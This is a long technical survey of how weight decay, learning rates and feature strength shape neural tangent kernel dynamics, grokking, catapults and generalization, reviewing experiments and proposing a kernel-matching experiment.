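In the small linear network with one training example, the kernel under gradient flow follows the growth equation exactly, with coupling a = 4f/n, where f is the output and n is the width. For a label of 1, the coupling is positive whenever the output is. Because it is proportional to the output, it is roughly constant only once the network has nearly fitted its label. It also falls as 1/n, so wider networks in NTK parameterization rebuild their kernels more slowly, and in very wide ones weight decay outpaces this growth. Pracher and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer networks with only 256 hidden units.

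### Tests on modular addition

In the most direct test, Pracher and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97 for 20,000 full-batch steps and computed its empirical NTK during training. For each pair of labels, they averaged the kernel entries over all pairs of examples with those labels, which gave a 97 × 97 matrix. They then rescaled the matrix to remove changes in overall size. The rescaling matters because weight decay alone would have shrunk the initial weights to 5% of their size by step 3,000.

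Between steps 3,000 and 20,000, a periodic pattern in this matrix became clearer, and its leading eigenvectors turned into waves across the 97 labels. Such waves suit modular addition because its labels are arranged in a circle. For much of this time, training accuracy was already at its maximum. In this one run, at least, the kernel therefore rotated toward the task after the network had fitted its data.

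In the second test, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 networks to add modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates η and 90 decay coefficients ρ. All the networks started from the same weights and trained for 24,000 steps on 368 of the 529 pairs. Those with small ηρ memorized the training pairs without generalizing, while those with larger ηρ generalized. When decay was very strong or the learning rate was very large, the networks either never fit the training pairs or fit them and later lost the fit.

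The theory gives a formula for each boundary between these outcomes, but most of the positions came from the data:

| Boundary | How Pracher and colleagues placed it |
|---|---|
| Between memorizing and generalizing | Fitted four numbers to 53 points on the observed boundary |
| Simple approximation to it, η proportional to 1/ρ | Fitted one constant to 34 points |
| Decay too strong for generalization | Calculated from the four fitted numbers |
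| Decay too strong to fit the training data | Chose the value that best separated the runs |
| Learning rate too large for stability | Matched to the observed boundary |

The fitted numbers are odd if taken literally. In rescaled units, Λ starts at 0.9282 and reaches the threshold at 0.9285, a rise of 0.03%, and the transition takes about 25 times as long as the growth equation implies. Pracher and colleagues treat the fitted numbers as effective values, not as measurements of how much the kernel grew. The calculated cutoff, ρ = 0.0007, is a weak prediction because it coincides with the upper end of the range used for the fit.

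The timing is better evidence. Among the networks that ended above 90% test accuracy, the step at which accuracy first reached 10% was roughly proportional to 1/(ηρ), with no exponent fitted. Chance accuracy is about 4%, so 10% marks only the beginning of the rise. Pracher and colleagues counted as grokking every network that ended above 90% on both training and test data, with or without a long delay.

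They repeated the experiment with 1,890 one-block Transformers, each trained for 60,000 steps, on a grid of 42 learning rates and 45 decay coefficients. Attention, biases and normalization layers make a Transformer non-homogeneous, so the formulas do not strictly apply. The pattern of results across the grid was still similar, and the time to reach 80% test accuracy was again proportional to 1/(ηρ), with a median of 0.92/(ηρ) steps. They fitted only the 1/ρ boundary and did not measure the kernels, so the Transformer results support the timing but do not test the mechanism.

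In a last experiment, Pracher and colleagues intervened on the kernel. For the first 3,000 steps, they added a penalty that pushed a network's label-averaged kernel toward that of a separately trained teacher network. They then removed the penalty and trained as usual. Across 40 pairs of runs with and without the penalty, it reduced the average step at which test accuracy first reached 50% from 20,200 to about 13,500. Better kernel alignment early in training therefore makes the network generalize sooner. The experiment does not establish that the remaining training error is what normally aligns the kernel. The teacher had also trained on a different random half of the number pairs, so its kernel could carry information about pairs that the student had not seen.

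### Models with fixed features grok on the same clock

Xu and colleagues proved that ridge regression with fixed features also groks after a delay proportional to 1/(ηρ), so a delay of this form does not show that features have changed.

The model is a weighted sum of fixed features, with more features than training examples and random initial weights. The weight vector has two parts. The first determines the outputs on the training examples, and gradient descent corrects it quickly. The second has no effect on those outputs, so only weight decay shrinks it, multiplying it by (1 − ηρ) at each step. But the second part affects predictions on new inputs, so the test error stays high until decay has removed it.

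With 100 examples, 1,000 random features, η = 1 and ρ = 0.0001, the bounds imply that the training error is below 0.01 after roughly 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above 0.01 until at least step 12,000. Xu and colleagues proved that the early fit, the long period of poor predictions and the eventual generalization all occur if there are enough examples and the features can represent the target exactly.

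In kernel regression terms, weight decay here removes what is left of the random initial function f₀ without changing the kernel, much as ensembling does.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, worked out the same process exactly for training with momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. If the decay term enters through the gradient, the hidden part of the weights shrinks by a factor of e in about (1 − β)/(ηρ) steps. If decay acts directly on the weights, this takes about 1/(ηρ) steps. With β = 0.95, η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.002, the times are about 480 and 10,000 steps. Weight decay and momentum settings therefore don't transfer between the two versions.

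Kim also showed that the delay comes only from hidden directions that leave the training outputs unchanged but change the outputs on new inputs. The other hidden directions affect no predictions. In a linear model, multiplying the component of the weights along the directions that cause the delay by a factor c, after the training data had been fitted, left the training outputs unchanged and shifted the delay by about 480 × log c steps, which matched the calculation.

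### Which measurement separates the two explanations?

Kim's test on a nonlinear network shows why timing cannot settle whether a network's features changed during training. Kim trained a two-layer network with 128 hidden units to add modulo 17, using 27 combinations of η, ρ and β. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy, the time to reach it scaled as (1 − β)/(ηρ) to the power 1.01, almost exactly as the fixed-feature theory predicts. In one run, the rate at which test loss fell late in training was also within 25% of the theory's prediction.

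At step 2,000, after the network had fitted its training data but before it generalized, Kim recorded which directions of weight change affected the network's outputs on new inputs but not on the training set. In a model with fixed features, the part of the weights along these directions should shrink at the decay rate. In Kim's network, it shrank several times more slowly. The derivatives of the output with respect to the weights had rotated in the meantime, so the network was learning features even though its timing matched that of a fixed-feature model.

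Measuring the kernel after the training data are fitted, with its overall size divided out, can therefore distinguish the explanations. If its eigenvectors stay fixed, weight decay is only removing what remains of the initialization, whereas if they rotate toward the task, the network's features are changing. The eigenvectors rotated in both Kim's network and Pracher and colleagues' network, though each result comes from a single random initialization.

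In a linearized homogeneous network of degree k, Euler's identity means that the initial weights contribute k f₀(x) to the output at x, where f₀ is the network's output at initialization. If f₀ is zero for every input, the initial weights contribute nothing to the output, so weight decay has no such contribution to remove. Lyu and colleagues made f₀ zero in their experiments with larger initial weights by setting the output weights to zero. Those networks still grokked, so the fixed-feature explanation does not account for them.

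Rotation shows that the features changed, but doesn't identify the cause. To test their mechanism, Pracher and colleagues would need to track the coupling a during a training run. They give a formula for calculating it from the error and the kernel, but in the grid experiments they inferred the kernel's strength from the boundary instead of measuring it. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody had rigorously proved grokking through a transition from the kernel regime to feature learning. The one-direction equation lets us calculate such a transition, but only if its assumptions hold.

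### Normalization turns weight decay into a learning rate

Many practical networks have normalization layers, which make the output insensitive to the scale of most weights. Decaying these weights cannot pull the output toward zero or leave an error in the way described above. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, worked out what the decay does instead.

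If the loss depends only on the direction of a weight vector w, the gradient is perpendicular to w and its size is proportional to 1/|w|. A step with learning rate η therefore has a length proportional to η/|w|. Divided by the length of the vector, this turns its direction by an amount proportional to

η/|w|²,

which is the effective learning rate. Halving the weights has the same effect on the direction as making the learning rate four times as large.

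Because gradient steps are perpendicular to w, each one makes the vector slightly longer. Without decay, the weights can only grow and the effective learning rate can only fall. Decay shortens them again. Let V be the variance of the gradient noise, measured for weights of length 1 and summed over all directions. If V is roughly constant, the two effects balance when

|w|² = √(ηV/(2ρ)), so that η/|w|² = √(2ηρ/V).

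The effective learning rate in equilibrium depends only on the product ηρ, which Li and colleagues call the intrinsic learning rate. With V = 1, the effective rate is 0.01 both for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005, where |w|² = 10, and for η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.005, where |w|² = 1. The weights approach equilibrium over about 1/(4ηρ) steps, or 5,000 in both cases.

Based on experiments, Li and colleagues conjecture that the function the network computes also reaches an equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηρ), and that this equilibrium does not depend on earlier learning rates. They found that training without a large initial learning rate could do just as well, and took this as evidence against the common view that a large rate is needed early on.

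Weight decay with coefficient ρ can also make a normalized network unstable at a learning rate η that was safe at first. The network's loss depends only on the direction of its weights w, so the sharpness is proportional to 1/|w|². Once the network fits its data, the gradient is close to zero, but decay keeps shrinking the weights. The sharpness therefore rises by a factor of e every 1/(2ηρ) steps until it passes 2/η. The loss then jumps, and the large gradients increase |w| again.

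Li and colleagues saw this happen in a 32-layer residual network trained by full-batch gradient descent on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with η = 1.6 and ρ = 0.0005. At those settings, the sharpness can grow by a factor of e in 625 steps. The network easily reached 100% training accuracy but could not stay there, and its loss kept swinging between zero and high values. Gradient flow would not produce these swings because it has no stability limit. In such a network, weight decay and a finite learning rate together cause an instability that either alone might not.

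### Weight decay keeps the gradient noise alive

The effective learning rate explains the effect of weight decay only for weights whose scale does not affect the network's output. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) give an explanation that also holds for other networks, based on the errors that weight decay leaves under cross-entropy loss.

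Without weight decay, a network that fits its data under this loss keeps enlarging its weights, and its errors and gradient noise shrink toward zero. Weight decay limits the size of the weights, so at a large constant learning rate the training loss levels off above zero. Each SGD step still includes the errors on its batch multiplied by the derivatives ∇f(xᵢ), so the steps keep pushing the weights randomly along these derivatives.

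D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the average path of the weights then nearly minimizes the ordinary loss with weight decay plus an extra penalty,

ησ² × (average of |∇f(xᵢ)|² over the training set),

where σ² is the typical squared error that remains. The average in the penalty is the average diagonal entry of the empirical NTK. If the conjecture is right, noise sustained by weight decay pushes training toward networks with a smaller kernel, beyond any direct effect of shrinking the weights. The reason is similar to that for swings at the edge of stability: random movements of the weights raise the loss more where the output is more sensitive to them.

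This differs from the mechanism of Pracher and colleagues, which works without noise and strengthens particular kernel directions. In both mechanisms, though, weight decay affects the kernel by keeping the training errors from vanishing.

The evidence for the conjecture comes from ResNet-18 networks that D'Angelo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. They started runs with large and small learning rates, then lowered the rate to 0.001 in every run. Runs with the same decay coefficient ended with the same training loss and weight norm, but those that had started with a large rate had lower test error. Therefore, neither the final weight norm nor the regularized loss can explain the benefit of decay.

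They also trained on Tiny-ImageNet for 200 epochs with many combinations of η and ρ. As ηρ rose, the remaining training loss and the noise rose, and the average squared derivative fell. Test error was lowest at an intermediate value of ηρ, so a smaller kernel is not always better. The pattern does not prove that the penalty caused the improvement. The derivation treats the gradient noise as Gaussian and assumes that the errors are about the same size on every example.

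The result seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that small learning rates can do equally well. One possible reason is that, at a fixed ρ, a smaller η lengthens the timescale 1/(ηρ), so a run with a fixed number of epochs may stop before weight decay has had its full effect.

In the 2020 comparison by Lee and colleagues, the flattened network also gained most when weight decay was combined with a large learning rate. But it was trained with squared loss, which gives the output a finite target, so the cross-entropy argument would need changes to explain that gain.

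Large language models differ because they usually see each piece of text only about once, so they have little opportunity to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay gave no regularizing benefit in these models. With Adam, it changed the effective learning rate, which lowered the training loss. It also kept training stable in bfloat16, a low-precision number format.

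## Do networks generalize better because they leave the kernel regime?

Large learning rates and weight decay can change a network's kernel, but it doesn't follow that the change makes the network more accurate on new data. Both settings also affect other things that matter for accuracy, such as the noise in training and the size of the weights.

Suppose a network trains on the full dataset with squared loss and no weight decay until it fits every label. If its kernel never changed, it would end at the kernel regression solution, whose formula does not contain the learning rate. So if two such runs start from the same weights, use different learning rates and end with different predictions, the kernel must have changed in at least one of them. Experiments are needed to determine whether the change improved generalization.

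### Accuracy at equal steps and at equal training time

Lewkowycz and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at many learning rates η. When every run had the same number of steps, test accuracy was highest at rates above the critical value 2/λ and close to 12/λ, the largest rate at which the networks trained successfully.

Comparing learning rates after the same number of steps favours large rates, because small ones move the weights less. Weight decay also has a stronger effect at large rates. Over the Wide ResNet's 12,000 training steps, a decay coefficient of 0.0005 would by itself shrink a weight to 43% of its starting value at the critical rate of 0.14, but to less than 1% at a rate of 0.8.

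Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, in which the learning rate times the number of steps was the same for every run. This also equalizes the total effect of weight decay. They then trained all the networks a little longer at the same small rate, so that the gradient noise at the end was equal. The convolutional network's accuracy was about the same at every rate up to the maximum, and it did not correlate with the top eigenvalue of the kernel. The Wide ResNet still did best above the critical rate, though the advantage of those higher rates was smaller when they doubled the decay coefficient. Each comparison used a single set of initial weights, so small differences may be due to chance.

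Lewkowycz and colleagues provide better evidence that the changed kernel improves accuracy. They trained the small network without gradient noise and linearized it after its catapult. The network was again most accurate at learning rates above the critical rate. At rates up to about 4/λ, the linearized copy was just as accurate, so the kernel after the catapult was enough to produce the network's accuracy. However, the network was most accurate at rates near 12/λ, where the copy no longer matched it.

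Zhu and colleagues also found better generalization in full-batch training, which has no gradient noise. Networks that went through several catapults generalized better and ended with a smaller kernel than networks that went through only one. Triggering the extra catapults required a higher learning rate, so the learning rate and the kernel changed together.

### Which patterns a network learns first

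A large learning rate can also help by changing the order in which a network learns. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, proved this for a two-layer network trained on data with two kinds of pattern:

- In the noisy pattern, a straight boundary separates the two classes, but there are so many noisy coordinates that the network needs many examples to find it.
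- The clean pattern points in one of three nearly identical directions, and the middle one has the opposite label from the other two. A few examples are enough to learn it, but only if the hidden units are arranged very precisely.

In a simplified version, 20% of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% only the clean one and 60% both. At a small learning rate, the network learns the clean pattern almost immediately. The 80% of examples that contain it then produce almost no error, so the network has to learn the noisy pattern from the other 20%. At a large rate, noise keeps disturbing the hidden units, so the network cannot hold the arrangement the clean pattern requires. It first learns the noisy pattern from the 80% of examples that contain that pattern, then learns the clean one once the learning rate falls.

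In Li, Wei and Ma's proof, the features change throughout training, mostly because of noise rather than the labels. The noise gradually replaces the random part of each hidden unit's weights with a new random draw, so the network can retain only what it can express with any such draw. They balance the noise against weight decay, as Chen and colleagues later did, so the kernel of a very wide network should stay close to its initial value. Comparing the kernel before and after training could therefore miss the effect of the noise.

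One experiment tested the idea by adding a small, easily memorized patch to CIFAR-10 images. Of the training images, 64% contained a photograph and the patch, 16% only the patch and 20% only a photograph. A Wide ResNet trained at a small learning rate memorized the patch quickly and reached about 70% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with about 83% when it trained on the original dataset. A network that started at a large learning rate memorized the patch only after the rate had fallen.

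When Li, Wei and Ma used a small learning rate but added noise before each activation function, the network still ignored the patch until they reduced the noise. On the original photographs, this noise raised the accuracy of a small-rate network by 4.72 points. So at least part of the usual benefit of a large learning rate comes from noise, which an engineer can add without exceeding the critical rate.

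In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024), Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues found that only a narrow range of initial learning rates helps generalization. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a constant rate, then either continued at a small rate or averaged the weights from several later points in training. They held the length of the weight vector constant to keep the effective learning rate fixed.

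The best final accuracy came from initial rates just above the convergence threshold, the largest constant rate at which the network can still fit its training data. This threshold differs from 2/λ, since a network can start above 2/λ and still converge after a catapult. At higher initial rates the advantage disappeared, unless the rate was lowered gradually.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues built a task with 16 features, each of which was enough to classify every input. Networks trained at small learning rates used all the features about equally and none of them reliably. Just above the threshold, networks relied heavily on a few features, and their test accuracy was highest. At still higher rates, they learned little from any feature. On CIFAR-10, the best initial rates made the network depend mainly on medium-sized details, and less on background colour or coarse shapes. These tests measure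 what a network responds to, but not how far its kernel moved.

### A task on which the kernel needs far more examples

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, constructed a task on which a network with weight decay provably beats its kernel. Each input has d coordinates, and only the first two determine the label:

| First coordinate | Second coordinate | Label |
|---|---|---|
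| 1 or −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 or −1 | −1 |

The other d − 2 coordinates are noise, each equal to 1 or −1 at random. Four ReLU units can solve the task by computing |x₁| − |x₂|.

Wei and colleagues trained with logistic loss and a very weak L2 penalty. They proved that, with m training examples, the network with the lowest penalized loss has test error of at most about √(d/m). It therefore needs on the order of d examples, while the kernel needs on the order of d². For d = 1,000, ignoring constants, the network needs a thousand examples and the kernel needs a million.

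The proof for the network uses the margin, which is the smallest value of y f(x) on the training set after rescaling the weight vector to length 1. When a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights lowers the logistic loss but increases the penalty. A network with a larger margin can reach the same loss with smaller weights. As the penalty's strength goes to zero, the margin of the network that minimizes the loss plus the penalty approaches the largest possible value.

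In the four-unit solution, eight weights have size 1, the rest are zero, and y f(x) is 1 on every example. The squared length of the weight vector is 8. Since the output is homogeneous of degree 2, rescaling the vector to length 1 gives a margin of 1/8, whatever d is. A standard bound then limits the test error to about

(length of an input) / (margin × √m).

The inputs have length of about √d, which gives √(d/m).

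The kernel method builds its predictions from infinitely many random features, each of which mixes all d coordinates, so concentrating on the first two would require very large coefficients. Wei and colleagues proved that with fewer than about d² examples, any prediction the kernel method can make relies mostly on the random mixtures. Together these mixtures can fit the training labels, but they also carry the noise into predictions on new inputs. The threshold is about d² because the initial kernel treats all directions in input space alike. The label equals x₁² − x₂², which is one of about d²/2 independent quadratic functions that the kernel gives equal weight before training.

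The theorem describes the best possible network, which ordinary training may not find. Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy form of gradient descent finds it in infinitely wide two-layer networks, but only under smoothness conditions that ReLU does not meet.

They also compared two-layer networks trained with and without weight decay on a different task with 200 examples, starting from the same large initial weights. Without decay, few hidden units changed which examples they responded to, so the network stayed close to the kernel regime. With decay, many more changed, and both the margin and the test accuracy were higher. The new features may not account for the whole improvement. At the settings used, decay alone would shrink the initial weights to about 14% of their size. This would remove most of the random initial function, and removing it can improve predictions even if the features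 are fixed.

### When learning features hurts

*Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini et al., 2022) compared the infinite-width NTK with wide, fully connected networks that learned features. On standard image datasets, the kernel made fewer errors, as it had in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

They attribute this to sparsity. If weight decay is very weak or the initial weights are small, the hidden units of a trained two-layer ReLU network end up pointing in a limited number of directions, at most about one per training example. The network's output bends sharply wherever one of these units switches on, so it is less smooth than the kernel's prediction. Relying on a few directions helps on Wei and colleagues' task, but it hurts when the correct output varies smoothly in every direction, because a few sharp bends approximate such a function poorly.

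Petrini and colleagues worked out the cost for random target functions on a sphere in d dimensions. The test error falls as m^(−β), where m is the number of training examples. For very smooth targets,

β = 2 + 2/(d − 1) for the NTK, and β = 1 + 3/(d − 1) for the feature-learning network.

In five dimensions, the exponent is 2.5 for the kernel and 1.75 for the network, so ten times as many examples reduce the kernel's error by a factor of about 316 but the network's by only about 56. For rough targets, the two exponents are equal. The derivation is partly heuristic, but its results matched simulations.

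Image labels are smooth in a similar sense, since slightly bending or stretching a photograph does not change what it shows. Petrini and colleagues measured how much small deformations changed each model's output, relative to random noise of the same size. The feature-learning networks were consistently more sensitive than the kernel. In convolutional networks, however, learning features makes the outputs less sensitive to deformations. Petrini and colleagues did not establish why.

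### Distance moved and accuracy gained

Leaving the kernel regime does not seem to be enough on its own to make a network generalize better. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones. They measured how far the kernel moved as 1 minus the similarity between the initial and final NTK, ignoring overall scale. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel moved by a similar amount with either set of labels, even though the shuffled labels contain nothing general to learn.

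A fully connected network trained on staircase functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ first gave a different result. With about 3,000 training examples or more, its kernel moved further for the true labels than for the shuffled ones, and its test error was orders of magnitude below that of its initial kernel. But when Göring and colleagues multiplied the network's output by 100, which makes training lazier, the difference in movement disappeared and the test error hardly changed.

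So the distance a kernel moves does not predict accuracy. The change can still matter, because two kernels can move equally far, one toward features that generalize and the other toward features that only help the network memorize. Kernel–target alignment measures direction as well as distance, but it could also rise for shuffled labels if researchers compute it on the training labels, so they would need to measure it on unseen examples.

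### Setting the strength of feature learning directly

The learning rate controls feature learning only indirectly. The feature-learning strength γ₀, which divides the network's output, controls it more directly. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) varied γ₀ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ together with the learning rate. They trained several architectures on new examples in every batch, so there was no fixed training set to overfit.

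Changing γ₀ also changes which learning rates are stable. Their simplest model has L layers, each with the same single weight w, which starts at 1. For a label of 1, the loss is

½ ((wᴸ − 1)/γ₀ − 1)².

At the minimum, wᴸ = 1 + γ₀. The curvature there is about L²/γ₀² for small γ₀ and about L² γ₀^(−2/L) for large γ₀. The largest stable learning rate is 2 divided by the curvature, so it grows first as γ₀² and then as γ₀^(2/L). With four layers, it is about 0.000012 at γ₀ = 0.01 and 12.5 at γ₀ = 10,000, so a rate that is large for one value of γ₀ can be tiny for another. The best learning rates in the real networks scaled the same way.

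When Atanasov and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each γ₀, accuracy rose with γ₀ and then levelled off. Networks with a large γ₀ took a long time to train because their loss plateaued while their features aligned with the labels. Catapults appeared only when γ₀ was small, so a network can leave the kernel regime and gain accuracy without a catapult.

The pattern is different when a network trains repeatedly on the same images. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, varied the output scale and the learning rate separately for a VGG and three ResNets, all trained to at least 99% training accuracy. An intermediate strength of feature learning was best. In one case on CIFAR-100, the best learning rate at the default output scale gave 53.57% test accuracy, while dividing the output by 16 and retuning the rate gave 59.76%. Dividing by larger numbers lowered accuracy.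 The benefit of choosing the right scale was larger on more complex synthetic images.

Yeom and colleagues explain this with a two-layer ReLU network trained to separate two noisy clusters. When feature learning is weak, the network overfits. When it is very strong, the hidden units turn toward a few directions determined by the training set before the loss has fallen much, and this early alignment also causes errors on new data. Both problems depend on a limited training set, which may be why Atanasov and colleagues saw no decline at large γ₀.

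### An experiment to isolate the cause

A grid like Yeom and colleagues' would be a good starting point because it varies the learning rate and the strength of feature learning separately. Researchers would also need to measure the kernel in every run and remove the other effects of the learning rate. To remove those effects, they should use full-batch training and squared loss, start every network with an output of zero, and train all the networks to the same training loss. The first runs should leave out weight decay.

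One half of the experiment varies the kernel's movement by changing γ₀. Because γ₀ also changes the critical learning rate, the ratio of the learning rate to the critical rate should stay fixed, at a value low enough to avoid both catapults and the edge of stability. If accuracy still changes with γ₀, kernel movement can affect generalization without a large learning rate.

The other half varies the learning rate while holding the kernel's movement fixed. Göring and colleagues' results show that matching the distance moved is not enough, so the kernels themselves have to match. Pracher and colleagues' penalty could do this by pulling the kernel of a network training at a small rate toward that of a network trained at a large rate on the same examples. If the small-rate network then became as accurate as the large-rate one, the kernel would be enough to explain the gain. If it remained less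 accurate even though the kernels matched, the large learning rate would have to be helping in some other way.

To test weight decay, the penalty could be reversed to keep the kernel at its initial value while the network trains with weight decay. Any remaining improvement in generalization would not come from new features.

Running the experiment on two kinds of task would help test whether changes in the kernel cause the differences in accuracy. If they do, transferring the large-rate kernel should improve predictions on a task like Wei and colleagues', where only a few directions matter, but worsen them for a fully connected network learning one of Petrini and colleagues' smooth functions.

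## What can kernel theory still explain about networks trained in practice?

Kernel theory can be useful even for a network whose kernel changes, because different uses of the theory make different demands on the kernel:

| Use | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Predicting how test error falls with more data | The initial kernel stays fixed throughout training |
| Describing fine-tuning | The kernel at the pretrained weights stays fixed during fine-tuning |
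| Judging whether a network will train well | The initial kernel describes the early part of training |
| Choosing a learning rate on a small network | The kernel's top eigenvalue follows a similar path in small and large networks |
| Attributing predictions to training examples | Someone records the kernel as it changes, or the network converges with weight decay |

### Error as the training set grows

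The test error of many networks falls roughly as m^(−β), where m is the number of training examples. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the exponent β differs between a network and its kernel. If the exponents were the same, the kernel would explain how the network benefits from data, even if the kernel's error were always a little higher.

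One experiment compared three models on telling dogs from horses in small synthetic photographs: a convolutional network, the network's empirical NTK at initialization, and its infinite-width NTK. The network used NTK parameterization. All three models used squared loss and the same SGD settings, with a learning rate below the critical value, so at infinite width they would agree.

The exponent was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width NTK and 0.185 for the empirical one. To halve its error, the network therefore needs about 10 times as much data, the infinite-width kernel 26 times and the empirical kernel 42 times. Vyas and colleagues then varied the network's training:

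| Change to the network | Exponent |
|---|---|
| None | 0.307 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 |
| Learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 |
| Full-batch gradient descent | 0.294 |
| No momentum | 0.310 |
| 16 channels in the first layer instead of 64 | 0.276 |
| 1,024 channels in the first layer | 0.279 |

Only the very small learning rate brought the exponent down to the kernels' range. Much of the network's advantage therefore depended on the learning rate, even though the standard rate was below the critical value. The edge of stability could explain this, but Vyas and colleagues did not measure sharpness. They also could not repeat the small-rate runs at other widths. On a synthetic task where the label was the product of two hidden signs, they reached rates so small that lowering them further changed nothing. Even at those rates the network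 beat both kernels, and larger rates improved it.

Widening the networks brought them closer to the infinite-width kernel, as theory predicts, but eventually made them worse. With a fixed training set of 4,000 images, error first fell as the network widened and then rose toward the kernel's error. The rise was clearer in a second task, judging whether a photographed digit was odd or even, which allowed training networks with up to 4,096 channels on 1,000 images.

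### Why a second-order correction is not enough

The quadratic model of Zhu and colleagues reproduces catapults, but it does not reproduce how a network's error falls with more training data. Vyas and colleagues trained the second-order expansion of their network around its initial weights, and its error did not fall with the same exponent as the network's.

They then took the second derivatives from a trained network instead, and built a model from the second-order term alone. When fitted to the network's training data, this model did almost as well as the network. The second derivatives had therefore adapted to the task, just as the kernel had. A theory that lets the kernel move but holds the second derivatives at their initial values misses this adaptation. Adding a third-order term might narrow the gap, but they did not test one.

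### The kernel after training

The empirical NTK at the end of training, or after-kernel, describes the network much better than the kernel at initialization does. Vyas and colleagues trained a network on m examples, computed its after-kernel and fitted that kernel to the same m examples. The fitted kernel was about as accurate as the network at every dataset size. It was also about as accurate when fitted to m fresh examples, so the after-kernel had not merely memorized the network's training set.

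But the after-kernel depends on how much data the network has seen. When after-kernels were fitted to only 500 examples, their error kept falling as the network's own training set grew from 500 to 1,024,000. When an after-kernel from a network trained on 16,000 examples was fitted to datasets of different sizes, its error fell with an exponent of only 0.103. For one from 64,000 examples, the exponent was 0.097. Both are below the initial kernel's exponent, probably because more data helps a kernel less when it already suits the task. The frozen kernel of a network trained once therefore can't be used to predict the benefit of a much larger dataset.

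The kernel also changes over most of training. For the first 140 batches, about half a pass through the data, it was nearly constant and the network behaved as its initial kernel predicts. After that, the error of a model fitted with the current kernel fell along a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, until the network's training error was below 5%. Earlier studies had described rapid change in the first few epochs and much slower change afterward. Vyas and colleagues argue that this slowdown appears only because the same steady improvement is plotted on linear axes.

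### Calculating a learned kernel without training a network

The after-kernel is available only after the network has been trained. Lauditi and colleagues tried to calculate the learned kernel directly, in infinitely wide networks that learn features. Their method for ordinary weight decay must follow all of training. A second method avoids this by adding random noise to every training step.

With noise and weight decay together, the weights settle into a fixed probability distribution instead of a single point, and this distribution doesn't depend on the path that training took. The relevant kernel Φ is the inner product of the last hidden layer's activations, averaged over units. With noise temperature T and squared loss, the prediction is

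f(x) = Φ(x, X) (Φ + ρT I)⁻¹ y,

which is kernel ridge regression with a kernel that depends on the labels.

A linear network with one hidden layer shows how the labels enter. Suppose the training inputs are uncorrelated, the label vector has length 1, ρ is 1 and the noise is vanishingly small. The kernel then starts at 1 in every direction and changes only along the labels, where its value c satisfies

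c = 1 + γ₀²/c.

When the feature-learning strength γ₀ is 0.1, c is 1.01, so the kernel hardly changes. When γ₀ is 1, c is 1.62. In deeper linear networks, the change grows from the first layer to the last.

On a CIFAR-10 task with two classes, aeroplanes and cars, both learned kernels had lower test loss than the fixed ones, except for a range of small training set sizes where the fixed kernels did better. The calculation is harder for deep nonlinear networks. For a five-layer ReLU network, Lauditi and colleagues started their solver from the trained network's kernels plus some noise, and it converged back to them. This shows that the trained kernels solve the equations, but the solver might not find them without a trained network to start from.

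### How wide is wide enough?

Practical networks might be closer to the kernel regime than the results of Vyas and colleagues suggest, because some are far wider. In *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025), Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues looked for the width at which kernel behaviour begins. They trained three- and four-layer fully connected networks on small sets of images, using Adam and cross-entropy loss, and computed two properties of the empirical NTK.

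The trace is the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues and measures its overall size. The effective rank measures how many eigenvectors matter. It is the exponential of the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue divided by the trace. Two equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 2, while fractions of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

In narrow networks, the effective rank at the end of training grew steadily with the width n. In wide ones it levelled off, and the relative change in the trace during training began to shrink, roughly as n^(−0.8) with three layers and n^(−0.7) with four. Nikolaou and colleagues took the width where this happened as the largest that supports feature learning. That width was about 500 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The feed-forward layers of some large language models are more than ten times as wide,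 with 14,336 units in Mistral-7B and up to 73,728 in Google's Gemma models.

These widths don't show that language models are in the kernel regime. The networks of Vyas and colleagues, which trained on up to 64,000 images, still learned features with 1,024 channels. The equivalence proofs require a width much larger than the number of examples, but language models train on far more tokens than they have units in a layer. Nikolaou and colleagues expect more complex data to change the transition. In the three-layer CIFAR-10 network, it already occurred at different widths for the two measures.

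The same study found that test loss can fall at the same rate while the kernel changes in opposite ways, which is a reason to examine both. Test loss fell with an exponent of about 0.5 both when the network widened on a small dataset and when the dataset grew for a small network, but the kernel's effective rank rose in the first case and fell in the second.

### Trainability and learning rates

The initial kernel can help predict whether a network will train, even if the kernel changes soon after training starts. For example, it explains why very deep ReLU networks are difficult to train. In a wide ReLU network without biases, two perpendicular inputs produce hidden activations with a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten. As the depth grows, the kernel's value for any two different inputs approaches the same constant. The kernel can then fit its training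 labels, but it gives the same prediction for every new input.

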